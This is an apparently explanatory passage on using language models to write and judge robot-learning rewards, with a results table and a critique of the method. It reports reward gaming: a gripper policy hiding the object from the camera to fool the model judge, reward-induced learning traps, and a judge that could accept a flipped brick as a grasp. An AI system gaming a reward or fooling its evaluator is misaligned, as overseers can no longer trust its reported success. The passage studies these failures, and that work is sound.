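| Source of the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Hand-written dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

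The method's main benefit is therefore better behaviour rather than more success, as Lee, Subramanian and colleagues say in the published version. On two tasks they studied more closely, adding the video analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. The method takes a lot of computation, because five rounds with four or eight rewards each mean 20 or 40 training runs per task. It also finds rewards by automated trial and error with a single learning algorithm, so they may be as overfitted as those in Booth and colleagues' study. It can still produce learning traps. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it, much as the brick-stacking arm kept hold of its brick.

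Letting a model judge success is the greater risk. GPT-4.1 rated alignment from five videos of each policy, and the researchers report no human ratings for comparison. GPT-5 wrote the rewards and judged the episodes during the search. Both judges are OpenAI models, so they may miss the same errors. Choosing the best of several rewards by a judge's score also favours any policy that fools the judge, as happened when the gripper hid the object from the camera.

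Another weakness of the judge in the search is that it is given the reward code and the value of each term at every step, and is told to cite those values as evidence. In one published analysis, it concluded that the robot had grasped a charger because the grasp reward had risen to 1. With the faulty height check from the brick-stacking study, the same reasoning would lead the judge to count a flipped brick as a grasp. Hiding the reward values would make its verdict more independent. A person can also check whether the judge is trustworthy by watching some of its highest-rated episodes.
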